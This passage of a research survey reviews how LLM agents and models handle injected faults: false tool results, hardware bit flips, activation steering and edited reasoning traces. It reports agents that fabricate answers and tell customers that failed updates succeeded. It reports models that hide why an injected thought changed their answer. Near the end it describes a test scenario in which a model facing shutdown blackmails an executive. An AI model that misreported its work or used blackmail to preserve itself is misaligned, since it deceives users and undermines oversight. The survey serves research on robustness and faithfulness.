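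The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues had the same agents act without writing out any reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length, and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Part of the disagreement may come from how Kraishan measured noticing. The judge relied on what the agent wrote after the result, so an agent that recognized the problem and tried something else without comment counted as not having noticed. The comparison also covered only three pairs of models, and the largest difference by far came from the Qwen pair.

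Agents can also trust their tools too little. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for errors such as skipping a tool that the task requires or ignoring its correct result. The best of 19 models used its tools cleanly in 86.33% of cases. A model that habitually overrode its tools could do well on tests that inject wrong values but would do badly on this benchmark.

### ReliabilityBench and the fault rate per step

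*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines injected tool faults with reworded tasks and repeated trials. The fault intensity λ sets how often tool calls fail. The perturbation level ε sets how heavily the tester rewords the task, for example with synonyms, reordered conditions or irrelevant details. The score R(k, ε, λ) is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. A program checks only the final state, such as whether the cheapest flight is booked in the right name, so the agent may take any steps to reach it.

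The experiments cover 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with k = 2 and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. At λ = 0.2, success fell by 7.5% for ReAct, an agent design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and by 10% for Reflexion, which also has the model write reflections on its failures.

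Further runs isolated the types of fault. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses, 96.25% with a mixture of faults, and 93.75% with rate limits, where a tool refuses a call because it has received too many. Each figure rests on 80 runs, so rate limits led to five failures and the mixture to three. Chance could easily produce that difference, which makes it weak support for Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most damage. Chance could also easily explain why ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Because the benchmark has only 1,280 runs in total, its design is more useful than its rankings.

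Its fault intensity also needs careful reading, because it applies to each tool call and not to each task. If every call fails independently with probability 0.2, the chance that a task with n calls meets at least one fault is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. For five calls this is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.328 = 0.672,

or about 67%. For two calls it is 36%, and for ten it is 89%. Longer tasks will therefore look more fragile even if the agent handles every single fault equally well. In Gupta's fault-free runs, the ReAct agent made 2.1 calls per scheduling task and 5.4 per travel task, so the same λ puts far more stress on travel. The setting labeled 0.2 also uses a failure rate of 17.5% in the benchmark's configuration, which brings the five-call figure down to 62%.

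### Evidence against a false result, and when it arrives

An agent that passes a false result on to a customer may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, taken from the τ-bench benchmark.

In one task, a customer asks the agent to change the flight on a reservation. When the agent calls the update tool, the tester blocks the change but lets the tool return "status: success". The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation, which still shows the old flight. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed and only then looks up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight, and still tells the customer that the flight has been changed. Both runs count as adoption, but only in the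 second did the agent disregard evidence it already had.

SSCBench records two moments in each run. T_E is the step at which all the contrary evidence has become visible to the model. T_S is the first step after the agent receives the false result in which it uses the affected fact. An agent relied on the falsehood despite timely evidence only if it adopted the falsehood and T_E < T_S. The evidence must also be enough to refute the falsehood. For example, a product record that lists an item's available versions does not contradict a false entry in an order until the agent can tell which version the customer bought.

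The benchmark has four types of fault, each with 30 cases. He and colleagues included a case only if the agent could reach the contrary evidence through its normal tools before it had to use the false fact. They tested five configurations, based on two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each configuration was given only the cases it had solved without a fault, which produced 1,191 faulted runs. The main analysis uses the first run of each case with each model, and the table gives the number of adoptions in those runs.

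| Fault | What the tester changes | Where the contrary evidence is | Adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | Moves the return flight to an earlier date | In the same result, which shows the outbound flight | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | Switches the category of payment | In the same result, as the payment identifier | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | Replaces an option of an ordered item | In a separate product record | 47 of 58 |
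| WriteEffect | Blocks an update but reports success | In the reservation, if the agent reads it again | 101 of 141 |

ReturnDate gives the clearest evidence of agents overlooking a visible contradiction. The return date was impossible for a round trip given the outbound flight, but every agent used it anyway.

For WriteEffect, the fault in the flight example, the adoption rate of 72% is a sound measure of how often the false confirmation spread. But only 17 of the 101 runs with adoption show an agent overriding contrary evidence it had already received. In 27 others, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the false fact, and in the remaining 57 it never appeared.

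In the paper's figures, agents saw the unchanged reservation in time in 57 of the 141 runs and adopted the falsehood in 17 of those, or 30%. They adopted it in all 84 runs where they did not see the reservation in time. Most of the variation between models in how often they adopted the falsehood came from whether they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna checked it before relying on the confirmation in all 29 of its runs and adopted the falsehood once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in any of its 30 runs and adopted the falsehood in all of them. At least 13 of the 17 adoptions that occurred despite seeing the reservation in time must have come from a single configuration, the smaller DeepSeek model, so those adoptions are weak evidence about agents in general.

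The agents themselves decided whether to look in these runs, so the comparisons don't prove that looking prevented the error. A paired experiment provides stronger evidence. When He and colleagues removed a cue in the SSCBench interface to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which agents did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115. Without the cue, no agent saw the evidence in time, and adoptions rose from 76 to all 115, so the cue had prevented a third of the errors.

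Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation after their first false claim, 26 no longer stood by the claim at the end of the run. Of the 17 that had seen the reservation before making the claim, 14 still stood by it, perhaps because they saw nothing new to make them reconsider. A test that counts only the agent's final position would rate the first group as recovered, although the customer had already received false information.

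Finding where an agent adopts a false result in a long transcript is hard to automate. Three human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether a run contained an adoption. A language-model judge, given a description of each fault, found exactly where the agent first relied on the falsehood in only 49% of the adopting runs. It also marked 16 of the 20 runs in which the agent resisted the fault as adoptions, apparently because it detected the fault and not the agent's reliance on it.

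### What the model contributes and what the harness contributes

A few lines of ordinary code can make an agent seem much more robust, because a harness can repeat a failed call without involving the model. If every attempt fails independently with probability 0.2, one automatic retry lowers the failure rate of a step to 0.2² = 0.04. The chance that a fault stops a five-step task then falls from 67% to 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%, and a second retry lowers it to 4%.

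In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) measured how much recovery code in the harness improves task success. Their orchestrator, the part of the harness that directs the steps of a task, classifies each failure and picks a matching response, such as repairing an argument, fetching fresh data or switching tools. It then verifies the outcome. The main benchmark simulates the model's behavior, so differences between methods come only from the harness. Over 100 tasks and fault rates of 0 to 0.5 per step, a fixed workflow without recovery succeeded in 70.1% of runs, simple retrying in 94.5%, and the self-healing orchestrator in 98.8%. Retrying alone accounts for 24.4 of the 28.7 points gained. The orchestrator's advantage over retrying was larger when each method had only one recovery attempt (94.0% against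 85.3%) and nearly disappeared with five (100% against 99.2%).

Retrying doesn't help with a silent fault, because no error triggers a retry. When tools returned wrong but plausible outputs, the methods without a verifier gave an undetected wrong answer in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs, while the orchestrator with a verifier never did. The wrong outputs came from a limited set of templates, so the verifier may not do as well on other errors. Tests with a live model were inconclusive. All three recovery methods completed every task in 90 live runs, and in another 60, 29 of 30 runs succeeded without the verifier and 30 of 30 with it.

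Retrying can also do harm if the tool changes something. If the confirmation of a ticket update gets lost, the agent may call the tool again and apply the update twice. The standard protection is idempotency, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. Xu gave each action a permanent identifier and had the receiving system refuse duplicates. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full system never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117 trials.

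Preventing duplicates did not reveal whether the action had taken place. The full system determines this through a reconciliation step that queries the receiving system. When Xu switched off only this step, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action. With the step on, the system resolved all 100. However, the full system ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when the fault affected its own record-keeping. The trials reuse 24 constructed cases, so they are not hundreds of independent situations. But because they replay stored model outputs, they show that a harness can produce both the errors and the recoveries without the model doing anything.

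A harness can also check the agent's work. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combines a stronger model with code that compares the agent's answer with the tool results. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With truncated data, however, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts after an error message, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. Its final check doesn't help much either, because a total computed from half of the rows matches the rows that the agent received.

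If the harness can recognize a suspect value, withholding it works better than warning the agent about it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, an unguarded agent gave wrong answers in 74.0% of cases, and attaching a warning to the suspect value reduced this only to 70.1%. Adding a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When the harness withheld the value, 1.7% of answers were wrong, and no model exceeded 4%. Error rates vary so much with a warning because the model can still use the suspect value. Withholding the value prevents this, but the agent then abstains instead of finding the right answer.

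A tester can measure the model's own contribution by keeping the harness fixed and changing the model. In the testbed of Kaynar and colleagues, the rate of correct answers after a fault ranged from 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. The size of that gap depends on what the harness permits. The harness normally stopped agents from changing the permissions on a blocked file. When the testers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on tasks with a blocked file rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0% to 4.2%. A comparison under the original rules would have missed most of this difference.

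## What happens when the fault is in the model's weights or activations?

A false tool result appears in the text, where the model could detect it. Testers can also leave the text unchanged and alter the model's weights or activations. The model then has nothing false to read unless it writes something false itself.

A language model is a stack of layers, about 30 in the small open models that most of these studies use. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, combines them using its weights and passes new numbers, the activations, to the next layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

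Testers alter a model's weights or activations by flipping bits to imitate hardware errors, adding a pattern that represents a concept to the activations, or copying activations from one run into another.

### How a flipped bit changes a number

Cosmic radiation, aging chips and low voltage can turn a stored 0 into a 1 without permanently damaging the hardware. Engineers call this a soft error. Hardware can also compute wrong results without any error signal, as *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows in real machines. To study many such faults, researchers flip the bits in software.

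Many models use 16-bit numbers with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If E is the value of the exponent bits and F that of the fraction bits, an ordinary number equals

± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

Lishan Yang's *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models* uses an example with E = 9 and F = 72, which represents 2⁻⁶ × 1.0703, or about 0.0167. The table shows how single bit flips change this value.

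| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.016724 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.016739 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.024536 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.008362 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1,096 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit raises E from 9 to 25, which multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Flipping the lowest fraction bit raises F from 72 to 73, which changes the number by less than 0.1%. The first error is about 72 million times as large as the second. If the original number lies between 1 and 2, flipping the highest exponent bit produces "not a number" (NaN), a code for invalid results. The NaN then spreads through later calculations.

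BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so a flip can cause a much larger error. The same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### How often the answer changes

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, injected more than 11 million faults into seven open models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters. They used questions that all the models had answered correctly and placed one fault at a random point in each run. They assumed that error-correcting memory protects the stored weights, so their faults imitate mistakes in arithmetic and affect only activations. (Old or cheap hardware often lacks such memory, as Chen, Tan and colleagues point out in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*.)

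A single random bit flip made 0.92% to 3.03% of answers wrong, depending on the model and the questions. When the testers flipped only exponent bits, the share reached 9.79% in the worst case.

*FT2* also proposes a protection that records the largest and smallest activations in vulnerable layers while the model generates its first token, doubles these limits, and clips any activations outside them for the rest of the answer. This removed 92.92% of the wrong answers on average and took 3.42% more time.

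*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports much higher failure rates. It injects faults into the individual instructions of the graphics processor, and on average 21.7% of runs were abnormal after one fault and 85.6% after eight. Part of the difference from *FT2* is probably that a bad instruction can crash the program as well as change a number. The paper describes the increase as severe degradation as errors accumulate, but eight independent faults would produce almost the same figure:

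1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ = 0.859.

The averages therefore give no sign that several faults together do more harm than their separate risks imply.

Damaged weights do more harm than damaged activations. A faulty weight affects the calculation for every token, while a faulty activation at first affects only one. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) flipped two bits in one weight and left the damage in place for the whole run. They flipped two bits because error-correcting memory can repair a single flip. Across all tasks and types of fault, performance fell by 2.28% on average. The largest drop, 13.09%, came from damaged weights in Qwen2.5-7B on the GSM8K word problems.

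### Which layers are vulnerable

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) compared faults at different depths. On a set of school science questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% without faults. It scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 layers, and about 80.3% with a fault in one of the last three. They attribute the difference to self-correction, since later layers can dampen an error from an earlier one. Early faults still lowered the score by three to four points, so the correction is only partial.

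The position within a layer mattered more. Huang and colleagues found that faults did the most damage in down_proj, the last weight matrix of the MLP. A fault there, in the final layer, lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 7 to 10 points in their three models. They argue that down_proj compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one, which concentrates the error. *FT2* also classes this matrix as critical. Sun, Zhu and colleagues, however, argue that a matrix is vulnerable if no operation shrinks extreme values between it and the next matrix.

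The explanations make different predictions about another matrix, up_proj, which lengthens the list but has no shrinking operation directly after it. *FT2* classifies it as critical. Huang and colleagues found it among the most resistant parts, but this isn't a clean test because Phi merges it with a neighboring matrix.

The papers also seem to disagree about how sensitive the first token of an answer is to faults. Huang and colleagues found it highly sensitive to arithmetic faults, but *FT2* corrects only NaNs at that token and still reports error rates below half a percent for faults there. The difference in tasks probably explains this, since the first token can be the whole answer in a multiple-choice test but is often a word like "the" in the open questions of *FT2*.

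### Whether a reasoning trace masks or spreads the fault

Some faults are obvious in the output, but others cause mistakes that a reader would be unlikely to blame on hardware. In one of Yang's examples, the model writes only exclamation marks. In another, it has to calculate the weight of a bag with 25 chocolate bars of 40 grams each and 80 candied apples of 20 grams each. After a fault, it writes "5 bars", does the remaining arithmetic correctly, and answers 1,800 grams instead of 2,600.

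A fault can also spread through the trace. In one problem, Raymond is six years older than Samantha, who is 31, and he had a son at 23. The undamaged model adds 6 to 31, gets 37, and concludes that the son was born 14 years ago. With a fault, it subtracts instead, writes that Raymond is 25, and two steps later concludes that the son was born two years ago.

On average, though, writing out the reasoning helped. Sun, Coalson and colleagues tested two models on GSM8K, both with their normal reasoning and with an instruction to give only the final number. When arithmetic faults occurred during the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to its fault-free level. With a damaged weight, it fell to about 90% of that level, still better than without reasoning. They conclude that models can recover from corrupted tokens in the reasoning trace.

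This comparison favors reasoning because the testers injected the arithmetic faults only while the model was writing the trace, and never during the final answer, when the model could not have corrected them. Each run also contained exactly one fault, regardless of its length. On real hardware, a 200-token solution takes about 200 times as many generation steps as a one-token answer, which gives the hardware many more chances to fail.

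The type of fault matters too. A temporary arithmetic fault leaves at most some wrong text, which the intact model can recheck. If a weight is damaged, the model rechecks its work with that same damaged weight.

Ordinary rounding can change a model's reasoning even without a fault. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or type of processors can cause rounding differences in early tokens that alter a reasoning model's later steps and affect its accuracy. A tester therefore needs fault-free runs on the same setup before attributing a changed answer to a bit flip.

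### Can a model detect a concept placed in its activations?

Bit flips are random, but testers can also make a change with a known meaning. Anthropic did this with its Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To find a pattern for a word such as "bread", the researchers recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. They then added this pattern v, multiplied by a strength s, to the activations h in one layer:

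h′ = h + s × v.

The prompt explained that researchers might inject a "thought" into the model and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then identified the thought correctly. The report had to come first because a model pushed by the injection to write "bread" could otherwise have inferred from its own words that something was wrong.

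Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best. Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. The 20% rate is for the layer and injection strength that worked best, with the layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Choosing these after trying many probably makes the rate slightly too high. With only 100 control trials, the true false-alarm rate could also be as high as about 3%. Even so, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large, especially since success also required naming the right concept.

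The model's reports of detecting an injected thought could have less interesting explanations. The injected pattern might make the model more likely to say yes to anything, but the same patterns did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions. The pattern might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a way to do so. The researchers therefore told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

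Part of the effect may be a general sensitivity to unusual activations. Random patterns also led the model to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but only at a much higher strength. The wording of the question also contributed to the effect. When the researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the injection.

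These results show that a model can sometimes report a disturbance that has left no evidence in the text. They don't show that it can correct one, because an injected concept is not a mistake and there is no right answer to return to. Injections can also mislead a model about its own output. When the researchers put an odd word in Claude's reply, Claude usually called it an accident. Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended if they had injected the matching concept beforehand.

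### Copying activations from a correct run

Testers use activation patching to try to locate where in the model a failure arises. They run the model on a problem it solves and on a version it fails, copy activations from the successful run into the failed one, and check whether the model now gives the right answer. Doing this one layer at a time shows at which layers the copied activations change the answer.

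Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied this to GSM8K problems that models solved in the original wording but failed after a harmless change, such as writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5". For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they took 60 such failures and replaced the activations at the tokens where the two versions differed. The table also includes results from deleting the output of one layer's MLP without copying any activations.

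| Model | Right answer restored by copying activations | Right answer restored by deleting an MLP's output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that failures in Llama-3 are localized, while those in Mistral and Qwen are spread across the network, but the deletion results make this less certain. Deleting an MLP's output restored more answers in every model than copying activations from the successful run did, even though deletion adds no information from that run. Many of these failures may be so marginal that almost any disturbance can reverse them. A failure also counted as restored if the intervention worked at any one of about 30 layers, which makes restoration by chance more likely. Copying activations from an unrelated problem would help separate these explanations.

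The result for Qwen is also hard to interpret. Copying the activations of every changed token at an early layer should nearly restore the original problem. But some rewordings change the number of tokens, which makes it difficult to match positions between the two runs.

Knowing the location of the failures didn't make them easy to fix. Han and colleagues retrained selected layers or added an average correction to the activations. Their best method repaired 12.2% of failures in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. They take this order as support for their classification, but each category had only one model, so the models could differ for other reasons.

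### Why tolerance of internal faults says little about false premises

A tester who injects an error into the text can see which statement misled the model. Changing a weight or activation also shows where inside the model a change can alter the answer, because the tester knows which number in which layer changed and can compare the result with a run that differs only in that number. The model's own mistakes may begin elsewhere.

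Models survive most bit flips because the change is too small to matter or because later operations shrink it, and neither mechanism detects false statements. If a trace contains "48 + 37 = 75", the activations it produces are ordinary for a sentence of that kind, so the limits in *FT2* would not clip them.

Changes to the model also affect the two kinds of tolerance differently. Von Recum and colleagues found that larger models recovered much better from wrong steps in their reasoning, but Sun, Coalson and colleagues found no clear relation between size and resistance to bit flips in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also found that compressing a model's weights to 4 or 8 bits made it almost immune to flips in those weights, because these small formats cannot hold extreme values. There is no reason to think that compression would also help a model reject a false premise.

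## Do injected faults predict how models handle their own mistakes?

Testers inject faults so that they know exactly what is wrong and where. Users mostly encounter natural errors, meaning mistakes that models make on their own. A high recovery rate on injected faults is good news for users only if models handle natural errors about as well.

The seeding estimate for software bugs relies on the same assumption. Suppose a tester adds 20 errors to a collection of reasoning traces and gives it to a checker, who may be a person or another model. The checker finds 16 of the injected errors and 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the checker has also found 80% of the natural errors, so the collection contained

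40 ÷ (16/20) = 50

of them, and ten remain undiscovered. But if the checker catches only 40% of natural errors, there are 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100, and 60 remain.

Injecting more errors would not reveal the problem. With only 20, the 95% range for the total is about 44 to 68, because the checker's true detection rate is uncertain. With 2,000, the range would be much narrower but still centered on 50.

### Artificial and real bugs in software

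Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption on real programs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They compared 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs with 230,000 "mutants", copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. They found that 73% of the real bugs were coupled to mutants, meaning that tests that detect those mutants also detect the bug. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants.

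Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs. This correlation is enough to justify using mutants to choose the better of two sets of tests, but not to justify the seeding estimate, which requires tests to catch mutants and real bugs at the same rate.

The bias can also go in either direction. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real bugs, but bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If a checker finds 40% of planted bugs but 80% of real ones, and it finds 40 real bugs, an estimate based on the planted bugs would put the total number of real bugs at 100 instead of 50. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that no earlier work had systematically examined how well artificial faults in neural networks represent real ones.

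### What a right answer after a fault can mean

A language model's response to an error is harder to classify than the result of a software test, which either passes or fails. If a model answers 12 in the library problem after the false line "48 + 37 = 75", it may have corrected the mistake, openly or silently. It may also have worked out the answer from the question without relying on the trace, in which case the test didn't measure error correction.

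*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) developed an early version of this test to find out whether models use their traces. One model rewrote a sentence of a trace to include a mistake, and the model under test continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the edited trace changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. This was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although the correct answer was slightly closer to 6%.

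Lanham and colleagues placed mistakes at different points in the model's reasoning and measured how often the final answer changed. The dependence score in the table is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over those points.

| Question set | Dependence score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
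| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, mistakes in the trace almost never changed the answer. The model scored 96% there with no trace at all, so it had little need to recover, and the result is weak evidence that it recovers well. Accuracy gains from writing a trace are also an unreliable measure of how much a model depends on it. On LogiQA, writing a trace hardly improved accuracy, yet a mistake in the trace changed almost a third of the model's answers.

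Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces in most tasks. This complicates the finding that recovery improves with model size, since a larger model might be better at catching errors or might need the trace less. The second explanation is less convincing for hard problems, where a model may write thousands of tokens to reach an answer it could not produce directly, whereas the traces in their study averaged four sentences.

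Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated open recoveries, in which the model wrote that there had been an error, from silent ones. They changed one number in traces that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for arithmetic word problems, and checked by hand that following the wrong number would lead to a wrong answer. They labeled the continuations themselves because they could not get a language model to do it accurately.

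If one process produced both open and silent recovery, making errors easier to notice should affect both in the same way. Yee and colleagues increased a number by either 1 or 101. All three models recovered more often from the larger error. In GPT-4, open recoveries rose and silent ones fell, while in the other two models most of the increase came from silent recoveries. Yee and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of recovery have different mechanisms. A tendency to comment more on odd-looking numbers could explain GPT-4's results, but not why Claude 3 Opus recovered openly slightly less often from the larger error.

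GPT-4 recovered most often when the error was a miscopied number that appeared correctly earlier in the text. It recovered less often from a wrong calculation result, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. Many tests cut the trace right after a single error, so their recovery rates may overstate how often models recover from natural errors they have already used in later steps.

### Harder problems lower recovery

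*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that in its main experiments, Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, recovered from injected errors less often on question sets where its ordinary accuracy was lower. The experiments used questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. It followed the injected error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

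These sets also differed in the kind of error, but a further comparison held that constant. After a change to a number, the model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The paper concludes that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. But on multistep arithmetic, false statements in words led to wrong answers in only 18.6% of continuations, so the kind of error also mattered a great deal there.

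Automatic scoring exaggerated how much more often the model followed the error on harder tasks. In a random sample, two human annotators found that it had done so in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The difference came from right answers that the automatic scoring had marked as wrong. The annotators' figures still rose with difficulty, from 0% on GSM8K to 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard.

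The division between open and silent recovery is much less stable. The share of recoveries that the judging model labeled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions. The rate of wrong answers is therefore a better basis for comparing studies.

Making the error bigger barely mattered in these experiments, although Yee and colleagues had found that it helped models recover. The studies tested different ranges of error sizes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* compared n + 1, 2n and 2n + 3, which turn a 7 into 8, 14 or 17. Yee and colleagues' larger error would turn it into 108.

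The effect of difficulty seriously limits how well injected faults predict the handling of natural errors, because models make most of their mistakes on hard questions, and injected-fault tests leave out the questions that the model gets wrong. Von Recum and colleagues used problems that even a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved. These were presumably easy for the 32-billion-parameter models, whose nearly perfect recovery may not extend to problems near the limit of their ability.

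### Silence doesn't show that the model ignored the fault

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the normal lists. They then started the models' reasoning traces with a thought that argued for leaving him out. In one version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. In a more extreme version, the reason was that he was human and the model hated humans.

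Across 50 such questions, DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item in 99.7% of its normal lists. That share fell to 43.6% after the plausible thought and 26.4% after the extreme one. Two Qwen3 models included it in fewer than 15% of lists after either thought.

When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave unrelated reasons. They disclosed the extreme thought in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies and the plausible one in 14.2% to 70.9%. There were 30,000 follow-up questions, as many as there were edited traces, so they seem to include cases where the item was not missing. The disclosure rates are therefore probably too low for models that often resisted the thought. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists that left the item out, its rate for the plausible thought would be 63% (35.3% ÷ 0.564). The same correction raises its rate for the extreme thought only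 from 5.1% to 7%.

The injected thoughts were instructions about matters of taste, not false steps in a calculation. Even so, if a model doesn't mention an injected sentence, that doesn't show the sentence had no influence. Comparing the model's answers with and without the sentence gives much better evidence.

### Training on injected errors

The most direct evidence that success on injected errors may not carry over to natural ones comes from a training experiment by Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to correct errors in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training traces, they replaced one to four correct steps, each with an error, the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct step. For example, a trace might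 add 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252, announce the mistake, and then give the right sum, 96,252. The models learned to write the announcement and the correction, but not the error.

To test the models on natural errors, Wu and colleagues trained versions of the same models only on error-free traces and collected the mistakes those versions made. They cut each trace right after the first mistake and had the correction-trained model continue it. The table shows how often that model announced the mistake.

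| Model and task | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Announcing an error was easier than fixing it. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. A tester who had used only injected errors would have expected nearly perfect correction. With the Sudoku figures, a checker that found 40 out of 500 natural errors would give a seeding estimate of about 43 natural errors in total.

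Wu and colleagues largely ruled out the obvious explanation, that the injected errors looked different from natural ones. They took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and had their error generator produce 10,000 candidate errors for each affected step. For every model, the candidates included the exact natural error in more than 95% of cases.

A more likely explanation is where the errors occur. A language model's only record of having written a sentence is the sentence itself, so if a tester inserts the exact error the model would have made, in the same place, the model continues in the same way. But the error generator chose steps at random, including many that the model could easily do correctly, while natural errors occur on steps that are hard for the model. A model that reliably adds 9,872 and 86,380 can correct an inserted wrong sum, but a model that tends to get that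 sum wrong may produce the same wrong answer when it checks.

The natural errors in this experiment came from a model closely related to the correction-trained one, so they only approximate that model's own mistakes. The models were also small and had learned from one pattern of correction. Larger reasoning models, which are trained on their own attempts during reinforcement learning, may do much better. Still, evidence from other studies is consistent with this experiment's result. Tsui's models caught few of their own uncorrected errors, and DeepSeek-R1 was worse at finding errors in its own traces than in those of other models.

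### Edits that the model would not have written

Wording can also make an edit unrepresentative. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call an edit "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and "off-policy" if not. They tested both kinds in a fictional scenario where a model manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes responds with blackmail.

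Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences to the trace that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or pointed out other options. Off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from another model or a different trace by the same model, had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

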